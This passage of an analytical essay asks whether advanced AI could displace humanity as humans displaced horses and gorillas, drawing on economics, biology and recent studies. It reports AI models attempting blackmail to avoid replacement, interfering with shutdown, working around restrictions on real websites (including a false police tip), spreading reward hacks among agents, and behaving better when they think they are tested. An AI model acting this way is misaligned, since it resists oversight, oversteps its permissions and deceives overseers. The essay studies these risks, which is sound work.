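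The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Tractors supplied 11% of farms' pulling power in 1920 and 97% in 1960. A working horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, so replacing horses also freed land for farmers to use. The area that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960.

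Comparative advantage did not save farm horses from being replaced by tractors. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 tons for a mile, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 tons for a mile. A farmer with one of each should use the horse to plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 tons. But if hauling those 10 tons earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but a horse still needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

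The number of horses and mules on American farms presumably fell mainly because owners stopped breeding replacements, not because they had their animals slaughtered. Federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the 314,000 that disappeared from farms in 1940, and the share stayed below half even at its later peak. Many farmers were fond of their old animals and kept them. By 1999, farms had 3.2 million horses, more than in 1960, almost all of them for recreation.

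People dominated horses throughout this history, while the number of horses rose and fell with people's need for them. Unlike horses, human workers can own land, vote and learn new trades, which gives them some protection. They might also keep their jobs if the tools they work with improve fast enough. In a simple model that accompanies *Learning more from horse employment history*, human labour eventually becomes obsolete if those tools improve by 1–2% a year while full automation improves by 10% or more.

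### Ants and sunlight

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that the reason humans don't do so doesn't apply to AI. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes or checking a wall for smoke. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3. Grace guesses that for $5 a day the colony could keep a small cafeteria's floor free of crumbs, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

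People can't take this work by force, and they can't trade for it because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. An ant may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. Even a very simple message would help both sides. For example, if ants understood that they would get a plate of honey for leaving a house, people wouldn't have to kill them.

AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not exist. But Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. Being able to communicate also hasn't helped apes much. In experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, chimpanzees gestured for a hidden reward as successfully as toddlers did, but no government negotiates with chimpanzees over forests. To make such a deal, chimpanzees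 would also need to offer people something worth more than the land.

In 2024 Yudkowsky replied to a related hope, that superintelligent systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room. He imagined these systems surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. To let sunlight reach Earth, they would have to leave a gap and give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky argued that they wouldn't do this just because the fraction is small. He made the comparison with Bernard Arnault, who doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it, although $77 is the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune.

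Trade might not get people their sunlight either. Nobody can sell Arnault a biscuit for $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could trade for their sunlight only if they used it to produce something the machines valued and couldn't make more cheaply themselves, which Yudkowsky thinks is unlikely. He adds that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes every worker goes on existing, which was not true of the horses.

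The reply rebuts the claim that a system with no interest in people would spare them because space is large. The same numbers are encouraging if the system cares about people even slightly. Yudkowsky himself notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Keeping people alive would take little of the available energy, but an AI would still need a reason to do it.

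### Living alongside a stronger species

Unequal species often live together without disaster. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both sides mutualism. People could wipe out honeybees but look after them instead, because bees pollinate crops. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young. The wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys, and the monkeys may get some protection from other predators.

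Species can also coexist by avoiding or ignoring each other. People avoid jellyfish that sting because swimming elsewhere is easier than exterminating them, and most people never think about plankton.

These examples support an argument against assuming that a misaligned AI would destroy people. Greater capability makes it easier to eliminate a rival, but also easier to avoid one or find a use for it, so capability alone doesn't determine which option is easiest. An AI that needed electricity could seize power stations or invent a better way of generating power. Desperate people can do a lot of damage, so the peaceful option might well be easier.

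That is a good reason not to treat catastrophe as automatic, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely. People were also indifferent to many of the rainforest species they harmed by clearing land. In the competition equations, the weaker population survives when the two populations need different enough resources, but an AI that wanted Earth's land and energy would be competing with people for the same ones. Counting the species that now live alongside people also leaves out those that people have already wiped out. Bees are safe for as long as nothing else pollinates crops more cheaply, and horses were similarly secure in 1900, before motor vehicles replaced them.

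People might also become something like pets. A house cat eats regularly and rarely meets a predator, but its owner decides whether it goes outdoors or has kittens. Humans in that position could be comfortable, perhaps more so than many are today, and still have no say in their future.

### Losing influence without a fight

People could become dependent on AI in this way even if no AI tried to rule them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that steady improvements in AI could eventually disempower humanity without any coordinated attempt to seize power. Institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If machines could fill almost all of these roles better or more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve human interests.

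In the economy, people would lose their wages and then their part in making decisions. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' work would have less reason to listen to them. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, which could change what people want. Until now, a society whose beliefs kept its members from working or staying alive would soon have failed, but such beliefs could last if machines did the work.

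Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to worsen losses in the others. People with less money have less influence over the government, which makes it harder for them to protect the money they have. Nobody has to intend this result. A company may contribute to it by making a sensible decision, such as replacing a manager with a cheaper and better AI system.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, disagrees with much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people could lose their wages without losing their wealth, because they would still own the capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax them. People with money would also influence culture by choosing what to pay for. Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who control the leading governments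 and AI companies would let themselves lose power while truthful AI advisers were warning them.

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either involve misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If a few people held nearly all the power, humanity would still control its own future, but most humans would have no part in that control.

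Defenders of the argument reply that owning capital is safe only while a government enforces property rights. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives on investments and loses them has no other income. Legal authority can also outlast real power. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it. That example partly supports Davidson, though, because English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II was deposed.

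Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, many companies compete to sell AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. The systems flatter their users and play down the long-term risks. People who hand more decisions to the systems get ahead of their rivals and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. More careful people keep some control but become a shrinking minority.

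Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In these scenarios, society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against changes that threatened them. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

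Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect, whether or not they are right. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause political upheaval before any such system exists. He calls this a "social singularity" and thinks that it, as well as the technology, could cause some of the most serious disruption.

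Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but resistance works best while institutions still need the people resisting. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines could do the work of the strikers and the soldiers, protesters would have much less to bargain with. Davidson suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until the problem starts to appear, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help them. By then, however, people might have lost some of the bargaining power needed to act on that understanding.

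## Whether AI would have a motive to displace people

The models of conflict and trade assume that an AI would want something people have. The premise Ngo was least sure of in his second species argument is a similar one, about large-scale goals. Several well-known scientists think the gorilla comparison fails on this point because it treats a wish to dominate as part of intelligence.

### Being clever and wanting to rule

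The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argues that human minds combine intelligence with urges to beat rivals and gather resources because both came from natural selection, which is competitive. A designed system could have the intelligence without the urges. Pinker compares the fear of an AI takeover to worrying that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. In an earlier version of the argument, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he complained that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

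In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador similarly argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They think people link the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank, and that a species descended from elephants might not make the same mistake. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Zador and LeCun suspect that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than intelligence. They also argue that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

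This is a good reply to the claim that a clever machine would want to be in charge simply because it was clever. It is a weaker reply to the gorilla comparison, because most of the people who displaced gorillas wanted farmland, timber or meat and had no wish to dominate them. Similarly, female elephants with no interest in rank can still trample a farmer's maize. The comparison requires only that an AI want something that people need.

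Pinker also considers machines that do harm while pursuing a harmless goal, as in Russell's Midas example. An AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they depend on engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful system but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also depend on a system that can rearrange matter but can't understand a simple request. He says that understanding what people mean is part of intelligence.

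Pinker was largely right about understanding, since today's language models usually grasp what people mean. But a system could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist often understands his victims' wishes without sharing them. Pinker's own distinction between thinking and wanting therefore weakens his answer to the Midas problem. He also wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, but MIRI notes that the leading AI companies now state it as their goal.

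### Different goals, similar means

The other reply to Pinker is that an AI might seek resources or continued operation as instrumental goals, because they help with many other goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions, since it can't win games while it is off. It would also have a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win.

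Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claimed that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which is close to what Pinker says. But he added that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same things to achieve them, including their own survival, better technology and more resources. On this view, the lack of a link between intelligence and goals isn't reassuring, because intelligence won't make a machine kind either.

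A simple count shows how the argument works. Suppose that switching an agent off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets the agent choose among n others. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one it prefers, the chance that it does better by staying on is

n / (n + 1).

The figure is 90% with nine outcomes to choose from and 99% with 99. The agent doesn't need to fear death or enjoy power.

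Russell put the point to LeCun in an online debate after the 2019 article. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If the probability that someone switches it off on the way is p, its chance of success is 1 − p. Preventing the switch-off would raise that chance to 1, so the robot will do it if it can, however small p is.

LeCun answered that nobody sensible would give a robot that objective alone, and that designers would include terms against harming people. If the coffee is worth 1 and interfering with the person carries a penalty c, the robot leaves the person alone whenever

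c > p.

LeCun's answer solves the toy problem, because a penalty above 1 is always enough. Outside it, designers need a penalty that covers every harmful shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. LeCun expects engineers to find and fix gaps in the penalty gradually, as they fixed problems with the turbojet. Russell worries about gaps that people notice only after a powerful system has used them.

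Carlsmith argues that a motive of this kind would be worse than an ordinary malfunction, because a system with a reason to keep its power would work against the people trying to correct it. Nuclear contamination, by comparison, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Philosophers have recently questioned how much the instrumental argument can prove. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and keep more options open later. He found no similar tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the argument supports predictions of catastrophe only weakly, at best.

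Developers also don't choose goals at random. If training gave a system a strong preference for stopping when told to, the count above would no longer apply. And a useful means can still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. An extra million dollars would help with almost anyone's plans, but very few people rob banks to get it.

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that talk of AI "goals" is misleading and that a highly intelligent system might have no goals of its own. This is more plausible for a chatbot that answers a question and stops than for an agent that works on one task for hours, whose success depends more on being able to continue. The instrumental argument is strongest for systems that plan far ahead, pursue large goals and have no strong objection to harming people, but it doesn't show that developers will build such systems.

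### Breeding and training

The largest difference between the two cases, which Carlsmith stressed, is that chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, while people choose what AI systems learn from, which behaviour to reward and which systems to release. He calls it "a substantially further question" whether that control will be good enough to produce the outcomes people want.

Animal breeding may be a better comparison than evolution in the wild. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich developed this idea in reply to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that natural selection already acts on AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass on their differences, and that these differences affect how well they survive and reproduce. Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three conditions because companies'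 models differ, new versions build on old ones, and unsuccessful models lose out in the market. He expects competition to favour systems that deceive people and seek power.

Boudry and Friederich agree that the conditions hold, but point out that they also hold for dogs. Breeders have selected against aggression toward people, so most dogs are friendly. Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since many choose their own mates, while AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people still decide which ones to develop and release.

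Boudry adds that competition can make products safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. Even hostile governments don't want weapons that turn on their makers. But he accepts that breeding superintelligent systems in a truly Darwinian contest, where the most ruthless ones survived and multiplied, could be very dangerous.

The airline example works partly because everyone notices a plane crash. Customers can easily tell when a chatbot is rude, but they may never find out that it gave them slanted advice. Darwin saw the same limit in animal breeding, writing in a passage Boudry quotes that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Developers have a similar problem because they mostly reward what a system does, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.

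A 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues shows how an AI can keep its skills in a new setting but pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend. They trained a simple AI agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. The agent became very good at collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. The training scores could not have revealed this problem, because going right and going to the coin had always earned the same reward.

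Breeding also leaves some old motives in place. Cattle are far more docile than their wild ancestors, but they still fight for their lives if a slaughterman doesn't stun them first. Boudry hopes AI can avoid this, since it has no wild ancestors, and thinks it shouldn't have any instinct for self-preservation. But developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about people who want to live, win and get their own way, so a model could pick up some of those patterns without evolving.

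Breeders have also always been more intelligent than their animals, so no dog has ever worked out what a breeder was testing for and behaved well on purpose. People can't count on being more intelligent than AI.

LeCun has more recently relied less on AI's lack of an evolutionary past and more on how engineers build it. In August 2025 he called for "objective-driven" systems that could act only to complete goals people gave them, within built-in guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy, which he compared to animal instincts. But he has long criticised today's language models as hard to control, so this reassurance applies to a kind of AI that companies mostly don't sell yet.

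### What models do when goals conflict

Researchers have tested AI motives more directly by giving a model a goal and then having people get in its way. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, did this with 16 models from several companies. Each model handled email for an invented firm. The emails showed that the firm was changing direction, was about to replace the model, or both, and they included embarrassing information about the executive responsible.

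Models often attempted blackmail when their goals conflicted with the firm's and they were also threatened with replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried it in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. With neither pressure, the models hardly ever tried it. Some also took harmful actions when their goals conflicted with the firm's but nobody was threatening to replace them, so a survival instinct can't be the whole explanation.

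The researchers deliberately made the situation extreme, leaving the model few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it thought it was in a test, compared with 55% of those where it wrote that the situation was real. Either it behaves worse when it believes the situation is real, or its written comments don't reliably show what drives its behaviour. If the first is true, reassuring test results would be hard to trust.

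Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) harshly criticises a similar exercise. The researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. It then received emails with great detail about the company's plans to abandon renewable energy and shut the chatbot down, and even a way to avoid this. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do." When the magazine asked him about it, he said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it needs to survive.

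Hinton's answer repeats the instrumental argument, and the exercise adds little to it. A model that is told only its goal matters, then shown a way to avoid being shut down, is partly following instructions when it takes it. It may also be imitating its training text, which includes plenty of fiction about computers that refuse to be switched off. But blackmail would do the same harm whether it came from a drive to survive or from imitating fiction.

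Small changes in a model's instructions can greatly affect whether it interferes with being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the interference stopped once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths. That suggests the models interfered more out of confusion about what people wanted than out of a desire to stay on. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered at times despite explicit instructions not to, so confusion may not explain every case.

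Evidence from unstaged incidents avoids some of the problems with staged scenarios. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Working around restrictions looks more like the behavior of Russell's coffee robot than an attempt to gain power, because restrictions can get in the way of almost any task.

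Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) examined cheating, another kind of shortcut. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to stop the spread, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

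A developer who tested these agents one at a time could conclude that they were honest and badly misjudge how they would behave in a team. But cheating on a task falls far short of joining forces against people. These studies found systems that sometimes take harmful shortcuts toward goals people gave them, and none found an AI that had formed its own ambition to displace humanity.

### Would a superior mind leave people alone?

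Elon Musk has compared people to apes in both a gloomy prediction about AI and a fairly hopeful one. In 2018, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans had pushed the other primates "into a very small habitat" and that the same could happen to people. In October 2026, on his biographer Walter Isaacson's podcast *The Builders*, he doubted that people could control digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence, 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) reports. But he thought it might have little interest in ruling them, much as people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest.

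In one Chinese version of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), chimpanzees live in a nature reserve, while in another, 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, they live in the jungle. The difference matters a great deal for chimpanzees because people deliberately keep loggers and farmers out of a reserve. Elsewhere, people have mostly ignored how chimpanzees live, but western chimpanzees have still declined steeply, while closely guarded mountain gorillas have increased.

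Indifference is safe only if the stronger side doesn't need the resources the weaker side lives on. In the same interview, Musk said that robots and industry in space could eventually make the economy a million times larger than Earth's today. He imagined part of that industry on the Moon, which would leave more room for people. But Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight applies to any indifferent system that expands on that scale.

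Musk also wants AI to be curious and seek the truth, because he thinks a curious AI would find a universe with humans more interesting than one without them. Human curiosity has had mixed results for apes. Jane Goodall's and Dian Fossey's field studies won chimpanzees and gorillas many supporters, but laboratories infected captive chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV to study the diseases. A few thousand people might also be enough to satisfy an AI's curiosity. For people to fare well, an AI would have to care about how their lives went, as well as find them interesting.

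Musk himself sounds far from certain that his approach will work. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* describes a July 2026 interview with The Economist in which he thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years. When asked whether he still put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% to 20%, he didn't deny it, but he thought the most likely result was great benefits for everyone.

Some people care about apes, and have spent money and risked their lives to protect them. But Pinker's objection is a problem for anyone who hopes AI would care about people in the same way. If an AI lacks the urge to dominate because it didn't evolve, it also lacks evolved sympathy and parental love. Developers would have to build in something similar, or hope the system learns it from human writing along with less welcome motives.

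In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He said that a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The example shows that the more intelligent side doesn't always dominate. But natural selection shaped mothers over millions of years to care for children who carry their genes. Developers would have to produce a similar attachment by training, then find out whether the system cared about people or had only learned to behave as if it did.

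If they succeeded, people would be far safer than gorillas in an unguarded forest, but their safety, like that of the mountain gorillas, would depend on that concern lasting.

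## Whether AI's abilities have become power

A motive to displace people would matter little in an AI system without the means to do so. AI now outperforms people at some difficult tasks, so it is possible to check how much power those abilities have given it.

On 21 November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, reported that a mathematician at the company Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, after working on it with the company's model Claude. It also reported that Anthropic had finished selling 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, raising more than $93 billion. None of that money went to Claude, which can't own anything. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but people and companies own the systems, hold the legal rights and make the formal decisions.

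An AI can therefore outdo nearly everyone at demanding intellectual work and have almost no power of its own. That counts against any version of the gorilla comparison that assumes ability automatically becomes power, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that are more capable or work with less supervision. Today's systems mostly do tasks that people give them, so nobody has seen how far they would get if they tried to take over. Similarly, a government whose army has never attempted a coup has learned that the army is obedient, but not whether it could win.

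The period of observation is also very short. Gorillas lived alongside *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000 years before humans did most of the damage, while AI systems have been proving major theorems for only months. The same digest lists an Ars Technica report in which an OpenAI board member warned that an AI takeover of society could be months away.

### What society permits

If an AI's power depends partly on what people let it do, as Grace argues, it starts at a disadvantage. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty help people gain power, and an AI may begin with none of them. Grace imagines AI systems that stay weak because they can't vote, hold property or draw a wage, and because most people distrust them.

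Permissions can change much faster than abilities. When the self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence, it could no longer run driverless cars, even though its software could steer as well as it had the day before. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say this is a big part of why Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo.

Employers have their own reason to limit what AI systems are permitted to do. Grace points out that people don't understand these systems well enough to be sure how they will behave, which makes a system less valuable than an equally skilled person wherever trust matters. But an AI can have some power without legal rights. An agent with a company's passwords and payment card, for example, can spend money it doesn't own. Grace mentions a subtler route, in which an AI is paid nothing for writing advertisements but slips in wording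 that slightly furthers its own goals.

Grace also doubts that independent AI agents would have a large lead over people who use AI as a tool. Someone who can multiply in their head is quicker at the supermarket than someone who has to find a calculator, but no better at choosing a mortgage, because using the calculator adds only seconds to a decision that takes weeks. A reader replied that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems will beat a person paired with one AI system. This has already happened in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the human on a mixed team can hardly do better than play the computer's move. Whether the same happens in business or politics depends on whether people still contribute something the AI lacks.

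### How much people have handed over

Good figures on how much authority people have passed to AI are hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a lot since then.

The leading laboratories now leave most of their programming to AI. A company can still require a person to review AI-written code before it is used. That keeps some control with people, but it takes time and money, so managers will be tempted to drop the review. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that requiring a person to approve every action usually cancels much of the benefit of automation. Either the person ends up approving everything, or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer lighter checks, such as audits and automatic cut-offs.

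People may also hand over decisions to AI without meaning to, by following its advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, and that most of their messages ask for information or practical guidance. To test how far people follow such advice, the researchers asked students 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI model. Depending on the student, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation measured how much the student still relied on the model.

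When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded them more often than the one that had always been right (48% versus 38%). In another of the experiments, people went along with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

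The questions were deliberately hard. An earlier group of 90 students averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing, and people who are close to guessing lose little by taking advice. They would presumably be less willing to take advice about their savings. Still, the result is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the market to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. That should work where customers notice the mistakes, but a bad system might keep their trust for a long time if they get no feedback, as with much legal or medical advice.

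### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks at which AI will beat people as thoroughly as it does at chess. On many other tasks, they argue, people are already near the limit of what is possible, and most of the remaining error comes from chance. As examples, they predicted in April 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

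The prediction about forecasting seemed likely to come true when they made it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds regular contests between AI "bots" and a team of its best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores since 2024. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won.

| Contest | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
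|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a question where the event happens, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of −20 therefore means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

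The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, which proved much closer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the prediction market consensus on a harder set of questions. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

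*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that employs many superforecasters, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) raises a different problem. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on the market questions, so a system can do well by copying it. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August, 442 did worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it.

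Live contests avoid the first problem. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that a bot led the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and that AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In July, the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, still estimated the best AI systems at around 31 points and the top professionals at 36. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions.

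The prediction has survived, but only just, because the bots have drawn level with people without meaningfully outperforming them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about chance, the bots should stay roughly where they are. They could equally be passing through the human range on their way up, and the change between spring and summer 2026 is too small to show which. Chess programs took about four decades to get from amateur play to beating the world champion, whereas the forecasting bots closed nearly all of a large gap in a year. The contests also mix geopolitics with economics, sport and much else, so they don't test the prediction exactly as worded.

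Even at equal accuracy, AI forecasting is much cheaper than human forecasting. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But he points out that nobody yet knows how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone trying to gain power needs to answer such questions, because planning depends on predicting what different actions would lead to. The money AI forecasts earn also goes to people. Astral Codex Ten relays claims by founders of forecasting companies that they have made large trading profits, which belong to the companies.

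### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is more doubtful. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate when it had personal information about the people it was debating. However, the prediction was about trained people, and GPT-4's human rivals had no special training.

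*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much tougher test, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

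| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 individual persuaders did better than the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

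Most of AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion therefore appears to be an exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people's lack of speed is irrelevant in most areas of life.

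The same team then tested persuasion with money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The effects on both opinions and donations faded. Five to 10 months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

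None of this quite tests the prediction, because giving 21 pence to a children's charity doesn't really go against anyone's interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier experiment with a £20 bonus, arguing that people often donate willingly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a closer test, in which people choose among invented investment funds and can then put a real bonus into their chosen strategy. But the bonus is only £1, and researchers can't ethically let an AI talk people out of their savings, so the prediction may not be formally settled for years.

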